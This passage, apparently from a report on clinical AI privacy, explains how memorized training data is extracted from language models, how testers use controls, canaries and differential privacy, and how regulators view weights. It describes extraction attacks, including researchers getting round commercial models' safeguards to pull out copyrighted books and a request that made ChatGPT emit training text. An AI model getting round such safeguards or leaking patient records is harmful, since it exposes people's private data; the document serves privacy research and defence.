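n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

If q is 0.001 and p is 0.95, the numerator is ln(0.05) = −2.9957 and the denominator is ln(0.999) = −0.0010005. Their ratio is 2,994.2, so it takes 2,995 tries. A program that sends a thousand requests a second would finish in three seconds.

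Suppose the target is a patient's ten-digit number, and the prompt is the sentence that comes before it in the letter. The model gives seven of the correct digits a probability of almost 100%. It gives each of the other three a probability of 10%, and some wrong digit a higher one. The probability of generating the whole number is therefore about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable digit, goes wrong at the first of those three digits however many times the tester repeats it. If the tester instead samples digits according to their probabilities, they have a 95% chance of getting the full number within about 2,995 tries.

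That person then has up to 2,995 different numbers and has to work out which is right. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check such information elsewhere, as a thief can with a credit card number. A patient portal that rejects invalid numbers would allow the same check.

A value of q means little until the tester compares it with the chance of guessing correctly. A random guess at a ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of being right, so a model that produces the number once in a thousand tries (q = 0.001) does ten million times better than chance. For a three-digit ward code, random guessing also gives a q of 0.001, so a model with that score may not have memorized anything.

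Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each. The passages appeared about as often as the formula predicted. If a hosted service doesn't show token probabilities, a tester has to generate the outputs, and the provider may limit how many requests one customer can send.

Exact matching also undercounts leaks, since a letter with one comma out of place still reveals the diagnosis. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, an older Meta model, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%. Adding the probabilities of two versions with small differences raised the total to 35.8%. On Wikipedia text, the researchers could extract 2.57% of sequences from OLMo 2 32B, an open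 model, when they allowed a few differences, compared with 1.42% when they required exact matches.

They did this with a program that keeps the 20 or so most likely partial answers at every step, rather than sampling at random. The whole search takes about as much computation as 20 tries. So the figure of 2,995 applies to someone who repeats a request, and a partner hospital that holds the weights could often find the patient's number with much less work.

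A few newer models, called diffusion language models, can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the formula to these models in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. Given the same opening text, diffusion models leaked substantially less personal information than ordinary ones. They leaked more when they filled in the blanks in smaller steps.

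### Extraction without supplying any of the record

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only its outputs. Some passages were rare and sensitive. Much of the material, including licences and computer code, came from text the model produced without any prompt.

Chatbots seemed safer because developers train them to answer questions instead of continuing text. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found an unusual kind of request that made ChatGPT go back to continuing text. Xiong and colleagues report that it then produced up to 150 times as much word-for-word training text as it did for typical requests. The conversational training had evidently hidden the memorized text without removing it.

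Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared how much training text models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it with how much they reproduce in a completion test. They used three models whose developers have published all the training data: Comma, which has 7 billion weights; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further on mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B. They generated 10,000 texts per model in each setting and searched the complete training data for matches. For OLMo 3, the search index alone took up 52 terabytes.

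The table shows how many outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The ranges cover the different models and collections of training data.

| What the model received | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences that are not in the training data | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentences on subjects close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
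| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The highest figure comes from OLMo 3, which mostly produced coding exercises and other code when given no prompt. Comma produced licences, code and template pages, and DFM Decoder produced formulaic notices from old newspapers. Little of this is sensitive, but the clinic's letters also contain a lot of formulaic text, with patients' details filled in.

When given the opening of a particular document, the model produced that document's real continuation in only 1.0–2.2% of its outputs. Most of the long matches came from other documents. A tester who looks only for one patient's letter could therefore miss a passage from another patient's letter in the same output.

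These were all base models, which haven't been trained as chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to the products that doctors use. The newest large model in these experiments, OLMo 3 32B, dates from November 2025, and it is unknown how far the results apply to models released since then.

Luo, Chen and colleagues asked three multilingual models for email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. They generated 20,000 outputs for each language and type of detail, totaling about 328 million tokens. Very few of the addresses and numbers were real ones from the training data. The models were fairly small, with at most 13 billion weights.

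### Controls

A model's output can match a training document even if the model hasn't memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reran a published method in which a program searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence. As the original researchers had reported, it worked with Llama 2 13B on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But it also worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The method's success with the Gretzky line is therefore not evidence that the model had memorized that line.

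A model can sometimes complete a passage it has never seen, so the same test should also be run on text that can't have been in its training data. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. When they gave the model 50 tokens and checked the next 10, it completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. A test without unseen passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorized.

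When asked to complete 50 tokens, the model succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and on only one unseen passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence that the model has kept a record, while a 10-token match is weak evidence unless its content is hard to guess. A patient's name and date of birth together take up roughly ten tokens, so a tester who looks for them needs controls.

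For a single text, Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a number. The tester scores the disputed text and N control texts, and calculates

(1 + the number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the model never saw the disputed letter, the letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all 999 controls, provided that the tester chose the letter and the controls in the same way.

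Zhang and colleagues would object to that condition, because letters from different periods are not really interchangeable and a disputed letter is hardly a random choice. Cooper and colleagues accept that a perfect match sometimes doesn't exist, and advise testers to describe their controls and qualify their claims. That advice seems good enough for a clinic deciding whether to release a model, but in court a provider's lawyers would challenge the clinic's choice of controls.

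Another control is to test the same text on a different model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models, whose training data included Ta-Nehisi Coates's book *We Were Eight Years in Power*, with Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of the book in pieces. Phi 4 could reproduce only four short passages, which it had probably learned from other sources. They included verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

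The tester also has to check whether the prompt contains clues to the record. Luo, Chen and colleagues gave their models the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model produced 527 of the email addresses (1.08%) and 118 of the phone numbers (0.23%). But for the email addresses it got right, an average of about 90% of the address was already in the prompt in some form, such as the person's name, compared with 50% for those it missed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only one or two digits. When the researchers counted only cases with little overlap between the prompt and the answer, the success rate fell to almost zero in all 32 languages.

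They conclude that earlier studies overstated how much personal information models memorize. That is a fair correction, but ignoring every case with a clue discards some in which the model had also memorized the address. The clue matters for deciding whether training caused the leak, but it makes no difference to the patient if a stranger ends up with a working email address.

### What a failed search shows

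If a model reproduces a long or unguessable part of a record, that proves the information is in its weights, as long as the tester didn't supply it and the system couldn't look it up. Many chatbots can search the web or a customer's files, so the tester has to turn those features off or use the model without them.

A failed search is much weaker evidence. If 300 tries produce nothing, the tries formula, used in reverse, lets the tester be 95% confident only that q is below about 1%. A search of that length would miss a letter with a 0.5% chance per try 22% of the time, and someone willing to make 2,000 tries would almost certainly get it.

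Even this limit applies only to one prompt. In their experiments on books, Cooper and colleagues gave the model openings of 25 to 800 tokens, and longer openings made more of each book extractable. Some passages did not come out at any of these lengths. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model lacks the record, because the refusal may come from a filter or from the model's training as a chatbot, and a partner hospital with the weights can remove both.

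Further training can bring out details that earlier tests missed. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly fine-tuned a model on new text and checked after each round which email addresses it would reproduce. In total, the new text caused the model to start reproducing 177 addresses. When the researchers removed text that overlapped with the addresses and repeated the training, all but 10 of these leaks disappeared. If the clinic tests a model in January and adds more letters in March, it needs to test again. Failing to find a record is just as inconclusive after an attempt to make the model unlearn it.

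Some text is in a model's weights but can't practically be extracted. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a book the same author published after the model's training as the control. The model gave 68.5% of the novel a higher probability than any comparable passage in the control, which is evidence of memorization. But only 12.3% of the novel is in passages with a 95% chance of coming out word for word within 100,000 tries. The least likely memorized passage would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand requests a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

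They therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison with controls and that someone could obtain within a realistic number of tries. This distinction helps the clinic separate what the file contains from what a recipient could get out of it. European regulators similarly ask whether anyone could obtain personal data by means reasonably likely to be used.

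### Famous books

The most striking results come from books that are widely copied or quoted online. In the 2025 experiments, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of reproducing per try covered 90.89% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43.26%. They then got the model to write a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from its first few words.

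The same model reproduced almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who had sued Meta over its use of his work. Passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 0.38% of the book. Across random passages from the whole collection, it reproduced about 0.6%. An author can't learn much about a particular book from that average or from the *Harry Potter* result, so the researchers measured each book separately.

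Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same with four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, kept asking it to continue, and measured the share of the book that came out in long, nearly exact blocks. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the share was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the text straight away. The researchers had to get round the safeguards of the other two, which took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 still refused to continue after the first chapter.

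These are each model's best single runs, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the models. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The results do show that a company's filters can't guarantee that memorized text stays inside a hosted model.

### A letter the model saw once

Kandpal's results suggest that a model would seldom memorize a discharge letter that, unlike *Harry Potter*, appeared only once in a provider's training data. A model trained on trillions of tokens also has very little capacity to store each document. *Apertus* is a set of open models trained to avoid word-for-word recall. Its developers tested the models on 10,672 book passages, and the 22 that the models reproduced most fully all came from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution.

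These passages escaped the safeguard because their copies differed slightly. During training, the method hides some tokens of each passage from the calculation that adjusts the weights, so that the model doesn't learn the complete text. It chooses which tokens to hide based on the surrounding words. If two copies differ by a single token, the method may hide different words in each, and the model can learn the whole passage from the two together. The same can happen with medical letters, because a patient's letters often repeat the same history with small changes. A letter that appears once may still have several near copies.

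Barmina and colleagues found that models can reproduce text that occurs only once in their training data. Counting only such text, 6.6% of Comma's outputs contained a match of 50 tokens or more when it had no prompt, and 5.1% did when the researchers gave it the opening of a document. For DFM Decoder on its Danish data, the figures were 4.6% and 3.8%.

Those results show that having only one copy of a passage in the data doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't measure the risk for a letter that a model processed only once. Comma's developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens from a collection of about 464 billion, so it processed each document about four times on average. DFM Decoder processed its Danish text about three times. Exact counting also treats a passage as unique if its near copies differ by a word.

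The evidence suggests that a stranger who doesn't have such a letter is very unlikely to get it word for word from a large model, and that a relative who has most of it has a better chance of getting a missing detail. Without a test, nobody can rule out that this letter is an exception. The provider could test for this far better than the clinic, because it has the weights and could calculate the probability of the patient's number directly. If the clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers, it has both the weights and the letters, and it can set some letters aside before training as controls.

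## Fine-tuning on records: who receives them and what leaks

Suppose the clinic has no suitable computers of its own, so it uses a provider's fine-tuning service to teach a model to draft letters in its style. It uploads a training file containing its 10,000 letters, starts a job and later gets the name of a new model that its software can call. The provider now has all the letters, whereas a prompt gave it only one, and it also has the weights produced by training on them.

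### The copies a hosted job makes

The training file is the most complete copy of the records. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, and neither qualifies for zero retention, according to its retention table. A clinic's zero-retention agreement can therefore cover the letters its doctors paste into prompts but not the letters it uses for fine-tuning. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that OpenAI promises not to share a customer's fine-tuned model with other customers or use it to train other models.

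Clinics often upload a second file of letters to check the model's progress on text it hasn't trained on. The service typically saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at intermediate stages of training. A clinic that picks an early checkpoint because it memorized less should delete the later ones, since they may still be available under the same account.

If the service uses LoRA, the fine-tuning job produces an adapter, which the provider loads on top of its ordinary model when the clinic sends a request. Other customers' requests don't use the adapter. Full fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the entire model. Deleting the training file doesn't change the adapter or the copy, so the clinic has to delete the fine-tuned model separately.

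Everyone who can query the finished model is also a possible recipient. With retrieval, the search software can check whether a receptionist may open a psychiatric letter before adding it to a prompt. Fine-tuned weights contain no separate letters to which permissions could be attached. The receptionist, the doctor and the software supplier that holds the access key all query a model trained on all 10,000 letters, and so do patients if the clinic uses the model in a chat window on its website.

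### Training for the clinic and training for the provider

If the provider trains the model as the clinic instructs and only the clinic uses it, the clinic needs the same contract as for prompts, either a business associate agreement under HIPAA or an Article 28 contract under the GDPR. The clinic also has to justify using the letters for training, because its doctors wrote them to continue patients' care.

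HIPAA lets a clinic use records for "health care operations", which include quality improvement and general administration. A letter-drafting tool fits that category fairly well, but the clinic must limit such uses to the minimum necessary information. A model can learn a clinic's style from letters without names and dates of birth, so the clinic would struggle to justify leaving them in. The GDPR's data minimisation principle raises the same question.

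A provider that trains its own general model on the letters is in a much weaker position. Under HIPAA, a business associate may use records only as its contract allows, and the contract may not allow anything the clinic couldn't lawfully do, with two exceptions. The first is for the provider's own management and administration. Almost any use of the letters would improve some product, so stretching this exception to cover training would remove most of the limit. The second is for data aggregation, which means combining several clients' records to analyse those clients' operations. This exception is a better fit for a model built from several hospitals' letters for those hospitals alone, but it doesn't fit a model the provider sells to everyone.

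A clinic should also check whether the contract lets the provider de-identify the letters. Such a clause may allow the provider to train on them, because HIPAA no longer applies to properly de-identified text. If the provider offers a discount in return for the right to train on identifiable letters, the clinic may be selling health information, which generally requires each patient's authorisation.

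In Europe, Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats an AI provider that processes records for a customer as the controller of any training it does for its own purposes. The provider then needs its own legal basis and, for health data, one of the grounds in Article 9. Those grounds don't include a company's legitimate interest in improving its product, so the provider would probably need explicit consent from patients with whom it has no direct relationship.

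The clinic's liability depends on what it agreed to. If the contract allowed the training, the clinic disclosed 10,000 letters to a third party for that party's own purposes. If the contract forbade it, the main breach is the provider's, although the clinic may have to show that it chose the provider carefully. Some cases are borderline. A provider that looks only at a job's loss figures to improve its service probably learns nothing about any patient, but one that keeps the letters to test the next version is using them for its own purposes.

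### What the providers' terms say about training

Providers treat business and consumer accounts differently. OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train on data from its business, healthcare and education products or its programming interface. Customers can agree to allow training, and OpenAI has at times offered developers free usage in return for sharing their prompts and outputs. A clinic needs to check that nobody has turned on data sharing for its account.

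By contrast, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, explains that the company trains ChatGPT further on individuals' conversations unless they opt out.

Anthropic used to leave consumer chats out of training by default. In August 2025 it announced that it would ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether to allow training, and it showed them a switch already set to allow it. Existing users had until October 8 to decide. Anthropic can store chats from people who allow training for up to five years, compared with 30 days for everyone else. The terms for business accounts and the API did not change. In September 2025, Google began using a sample of the files people upload to its Gemini app to improve its services, unless they turn the setting off.

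ConductAtlas quotes a term under which Anthropic trains on material that users submit with feedback, even if they have opted out of training. If a doctor who has opted out pastes in a letter and then uses the feedback button to report a poor summary, the letter may therefore be used for training.

### Planted strings and the exposure score

A clinic that controls the training file can measure memorization more cleanly than an outsider can, by planting secrets in the file. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues developed this method in 2019. The clinic adds some invented letters, each containing a random number, trains the model, and then checks how much more probability the model assigns to those numbers than to other random numbers. Researchers call the planted strings canaries. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), which concerns models that generate artificial patient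 records, notes that a model can recover a random string only by memorizing it.

The result is an exposure score. The tester ranks all possible strings by how likely the model considers each one, and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the true string)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the model ranks the planted number first, log₂ of its rank is zero and the exposure is about 29.9 bits, which is complete memorization. If the number ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 19.9 bits. If it ranks halfway down the list, the exposure is one bit.

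The probability of reaching a given exposure by chance halves with each additional bit. About one in 1,000 numbers reaches ten bits or more this way, and the average exposure by chance is around 1.4 bits.

Running the model on a billion numbers would take a long time, so a tester can compare the planted number with a million random alternatives instead. If the model gives the planted number a higher probability than any of them, the number's exposure is probably around 20 bits or more. The test requires the model's probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide.

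A clean result proves less when fewer strings are planted, just as it does when an extraction test makes fewer tries. If the clinic plants 25 strings and recovers none, it can be 95% confident only that the model memorizes fewer than about 11% of such strings. The strings also have to resemble the information the clinic is worried about leaking. A random number in an invented letter is a fair stand-in for a patient number, but the clinic can learn little from it about whether the model will reveal a diagnosis in other words.

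### Repetition and adapters

Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, planted 100 random strings of 64 DNA letters in the training data of models that process DNA. They included a quarter of the strings once each and the others 5, 10 or 20 times. The training sets had 1,000 sequences, about the scale of a small patient study. After training, they gave each model the beginning of a string and tested whether it could recover the rest.

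The researchers trained all the weights of a small model, which recovered 8–12% of the strings that appeared once in the training data and 88–100% of those that appeared 20 times. DNABERT-2, which learned by filling in gaps instead of continuing text, recovered 12–15% of strings however often they appeared. The researchers trained only an adapter for Evo, the largest model, which has 7 billion weights. On real genomes, Evo recovered every string, including those that appeared once.

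The same experiments also measured perplexity, and the results make these percentages hard to interpret. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so for DNA a perplexity of 4 means a random guess and 1 means certainty. The small model recovered about half of all the planted strings, but its average perplexity on them was between 3.8 and 3.9, compared with about 2.5 for Evo on real genomes. Models that could reproduce the strings should have scored much closer to 1. The recovery test ranked the true string against at most 1,000 candidates, so it may have counted strings as recovered when the model only modestly preferred them. The rise in recovery with repetition is more convincing than the exact rates.

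Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about adapters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, repeating each text up to 20 times, then generated 1,000 texts from each model and ran them through a plagiarism detector. The detector found paraphrased training text in more than half of the outputs after full fine-tuning with 20 copies, but almost nothing after fine-tuning with adapters, regardless of the number of copies.

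The two studies measured different things. Wang and Li gave their models no part of the training text, so they measured what a model produces unprompted. Nemecek and colleagues supplied the start of each string, as a relative or coworker who knows part of a letter could. They also used an adapter on a far larger model, and they didn't train that model in full for comparison. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, adapters stored most of the information contained in planted two-digit numbers, which also suggests that an adapter can hold details the model rarely produces unprompted. An adapter limits how much a model can memorize, but a clinic shouldn't rely on one alone to protect privacy.

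Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a slightly altered copy of a text can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Five nearly identical letters about one patient could thus have about the same effect as four exact copies of one letter. Software that removes only exact duplicates would leave all five in the training file.

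### What models trained on patient notes reveal

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* provides the clearest evidence of harm to patients. The researchers took Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it for three passes on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of information.

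When the prompt gave the details on an appointment reminder (the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice), 95.9% of the outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from that patient's notes. The copied text came from an average of 2.8 different notes, so details about one visit led the model to reproduce text from notes on others.

About 36% of the copied tokens were harmless template phrases, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have, so the researchers also tested whether the outputs revealed sensitive diagnoses. The table gives the chance that the test ranked a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

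| What the person asking knows | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medication | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Appointment details and the reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Given the appointment details, the model was right about the patient's status every time it mentioned HIV, although only about half of the patients tested had HIV. For abortion it was right 98% of the time. In the same test on similar patients whose notes weren't in the training data, the score with appointment details was 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV, so most of the leak came from training and not from guesses based on age or sex.

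Strangers with only public information learned almost nothing, but billing staff and family members have appointment details, and many of them aren't allowed to read the notes. The set-up made leakage more likely than it might be elsewhere, because the researchers included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis and tested a model that hadn't been trained as a chatbot. Still, the clinic's plan is similar, since its model would also learn to write whole documents about named patients.

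Models that learn a narrower task can leak less. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues used 26,306 German discharge summaries, the closest match to the clinic's letters. They trained adapters to write each summary's follow-up plan from the rest of its text. Patients' and doctors' names appeared in the input but not in the plans.

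The researchers gave the original and fine-tuned versions of a model with about 1 billion weights the 50 tokens before a name and asked for the name. Each version got about one right. When the researchers added the name's first letter, the fine-tuned version got an average of 46 right over several training runs, compared with 25 for the original. With models of 8 to 12 billion weights, fine-tuning didn't consistently increase the number. These larger models already guessed more names correctly before fine-tuning on the summaries, so without the originals as a control, those guesses would have looked like a result of the training.

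How often a name appeared in the summaries also predicted little here, explaining less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model produced them only after the researchers raised the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, about tenfold. Headers don't help a model write a follow-up plan, which may be why the model learned little from them. Tests with planted strings and repeated passages show that repetition matters when a model has to learn the repeated text. The German results suggest that the clinic could lower the risk by training its model to produce only the parts of a letter the clinic needs from it, and having ordinary software fill in names and numbers.

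Li and colleagues recovered 3,192 items of protected health information from a model fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records to suggest diagnoses. Of those items, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Some of the ages could be lucky guesses. Fine-tuning raised the share of cases in which the model's first suggestion was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%.

The leak grew with the length of the prompt. When the researchers supplied 50 tokens of a record, the rate of 30-token matches was 2.3%. With 500 tokens it was 28.2%, but the rate was already 7.2% before fine-tuning, presumably because long medical prompts lead to predictable text.

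They also read 200 outputs that overlapped with the training records and found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use and family circumstances. A clinic that relies on similar software to clean its letters before training would leave some such details in.

Differences between starting models probably explain much of the gap in leakage that one study found between languages. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, started from a different small model for each of four languages and fine-tuned it on 10,000 medical sentences in that language. With a five-word prompt, the Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 distinct passages and the English one fewer than 1,000. Szep and colleagues instead trained one model on seven languages at once, using invented financial documents, and Italian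 leaked less than English by a few percentage points.

### Why stopping early protects rare details least

Developers usually stop fine-tuning when the model stops improving on text it hasn't seen. This helps with privacy, since further passes mostly teach the model the details of individual records. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a second model, accuracy peaked after seven passes, when the rate of 30-token matches was 7.5%. After ten passes, accuracy had fallen and the rate had risen to 11.6%. But the rate had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, well before accuracy peaked.

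*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The researchers trained models on invented job applications, mixed with a few in which the model had to give the applicant's favourite number. This was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could only memorize it. When the researchers trained on the favourite-number examples alone, the best stopping point came after one pass through the data. In the mixture, the model kept getting better at the ordinary applications for several more passes, and each pass gave it another chance to memorize the numbers. When the favourite-number examples made up 1% of the mixture, the model memorized the numbers far more strongly than when it trained on those examples alone.

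A patient number in an otherwise routine letter is like the favourite number, because the clinic would stop training when the drafts stop improving, and that depends on the thousands of ordinary sentences. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found more memorization with smaller training sets and higher learning rates, but no consistent effect of model size when they stopped training at the best point.

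Averages over all patients can hide the same problem. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Moritz Knolle and colleagues on medical imaging models, in which membership inference barely beat chance overall but worked almost perfectly on some patients, who came disproportionately from underrepresented groups. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues compared medical image models trained with and without particular images and found memorization in every combination of model and dataset. The rarest type of image was not the most memorized, so rarity isn't the whole explanation.

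### Differential privacy

All these measures reduce memorization without promising a limit. Differential privacy gives a limit in advance, by making sure that no single record can change the trained model very much. If S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reveal a particular patient number, then

P(training with the letter gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training without it gives a result in S) + δ

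The same holds with the two sides swapped. ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. δ should be well below one divided by the number of records. Szep and colleagues used a δ of one in 100,000.

To do this, the training software calculates each letter's adjustment to the weights separately. It shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, adds up the adjustments for a batch of letters and then adds random noise to the total. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, so the software tracks the total used.

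The factor e^ε grows quickly as ε increases. The last column of the table gives the highest certainty someone could reach, by studying the model, about whether a letter was in the training data, if they started at 50% and δ is ignored.

| ε | e^ε | Greatest certainty that the letter was in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 6 | 403 | 99.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

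The protection from an ε of 8 depends on how hard the secret is to guess, so it can be useful despite how weak it looks in this table. Without the letter, one guess at a random nine-digit number has a one in a billion chance of being right. Multiplying that by 2,981 and adding δ gives a limit of about one in 77,000, and 1,000 guesses would have at most a 0.3% chance. For a diagnosis that a model would have suggested 10% of the time anyway, an ε of 1 keeps the chance below about 27%, but an ε of 8 sets no limit. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much less well.

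The guarantee applies to whatever the clinic defines as one record. If a record is one letter, a patient with five letters gets a weaker guarantee. At an ε of 1 per letter, the factor for all five is up to e^5, or about 148. The clinic should therefore group the letters by patient before training and apply the limit to each patient. Szep and colleagues couldn't test this because their data didn't show which summaries belonged to the same person.

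Differential privacy doesn't hide anything that a model could learn without the record. With a model of 8 billion weights, Szep and colleagues got 13 exact names after private training and 8 after ordinary fine-tuning. The original model also produced 13, so the higher count doesn't show that private training failed. With the smaller model, private training reduced the average number of outputs containing any name in the dataset from 1,562 to 327.

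### What differential privacy costs

The measured loss in performance from private training varies a lot between studies. Szep and colleagues scored how closely generated follow-up plans matched the real ones in meaning. The original model scored 0.523, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 0.719, and private training reached 0.701, keeping about 90% of the gain. They also found that the results of private training varied considerably between runs.

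*PrivMedChat* (2026) describes a medical chatbot whose perplexity fell from 37.3 to 20.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and to between 24.3 and 25.3 with private training, so private training achieved about 70% of the improvement. A smaller privacy budget didn't consistently make the chatbot worse. Other language models, acting as judges, scored private training slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning, 2.48 against 2.40. The privately trained chatbot's score rose to 2.86 after an additional stage of private training, which the ordinary version didn't have.

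The results in *TRAP* are much less favourable. On real medical cases with invented patient identifiers, differential privacy reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only when most of the gains from fine-tuning were lost. Part of the difference is in the scoring. A follow-up plan can be close in meaning to the real one despite many small errors, whereas Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how well the model predicted each token of the diagnosis. They also used a stricter privacy standard, because they sought settings at which their tests could no longer detect memorization.

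Fine-tuning can itself make a model less accurate. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 57.4% of the questions on a clinical knowledge test correctly before fine-tuning on medical text, 26.8% afterwards and 21.5% with private training. The questions have four options, so both fine-tuned versions were close to guessing. A clinic should check that fine-tuning improves the model at all before it considers how much accuracy it would lose to private training.

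How a developer applies differential privacy also matters. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compares methods of building a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes. One method trains a small model privately on the real notes. Another trains a larger model privately and has it write artificial notes for the small one to learn from. The best results came from a version of the second method in which the small model never trained on a real note but also learned from the larger model's probabilities.

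Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a less demanding alternative that has no formal guarantee. The clinic would split its letters in half by patient and train a reference model on one half. It would then train the real model on the other half, with a penalty for every token to which the real model gives a higher probability than the reference model does. Both models can learn that "twice daily" follows a drug's name, so the penalty leaves such phrases alone, but it discourages the real model from memorizing a patient's number that the reference model has never seen. In their tests, this removed most of the measurable memorization with little loss of quality. However, the final model learns directly from only half of the letters, and they haven't tested the method against an attacker who adapts to it.

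A clinic can use these methods only if whoever runs the training supports them, which may rule out a hosted service. Private training also protects patients only from people who query the finished model or hold its weights. A provider that runs the training still receives every letter in readable form.

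## Whether regulators treat weights as personal data

When the clinic gives its fine-tuned weights to the partner hospital, the hospital receives a large file of numbers but no letters. If the law treats those numbers as personal data, the clinic has transferred patient records and needs as good a justification as it would for sending the letters. Otherwise, it has handed over software. European regulators at first took opposing positions on this question, but since the end of 2024 their common position has been to decide it model by model.

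### The Hamburg argument

In its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, the Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) made the fullest official case that weights are not personal data.

Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the commissioner argues that none of these fragments contains information about a person. Training then adjusts the numbers that relate tokens to each other, so that "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller", for example, than by "he", which would produce *Mühe*, the German word for effort. According to the commissioner, these numbers describe patterns in the language, not a woman called Mia Müller. On this view, the file doesn't contain her name, and a chatbot that writes "Mia Müller has lied" is composing a new sentence.

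The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice has applied that definition to IP addresses, exam answers, official memos on residence applications, vehicle identification numbers, and the character strings that record a web user's advertising choices. The commissioner argues that each of these has a targeted link to one person or that person's property, even if identifying the person requires another database. In the commissioner's view, tokens and the relationships between them have no such link, so nobody could use the weights to identify a person, whatever means they had.

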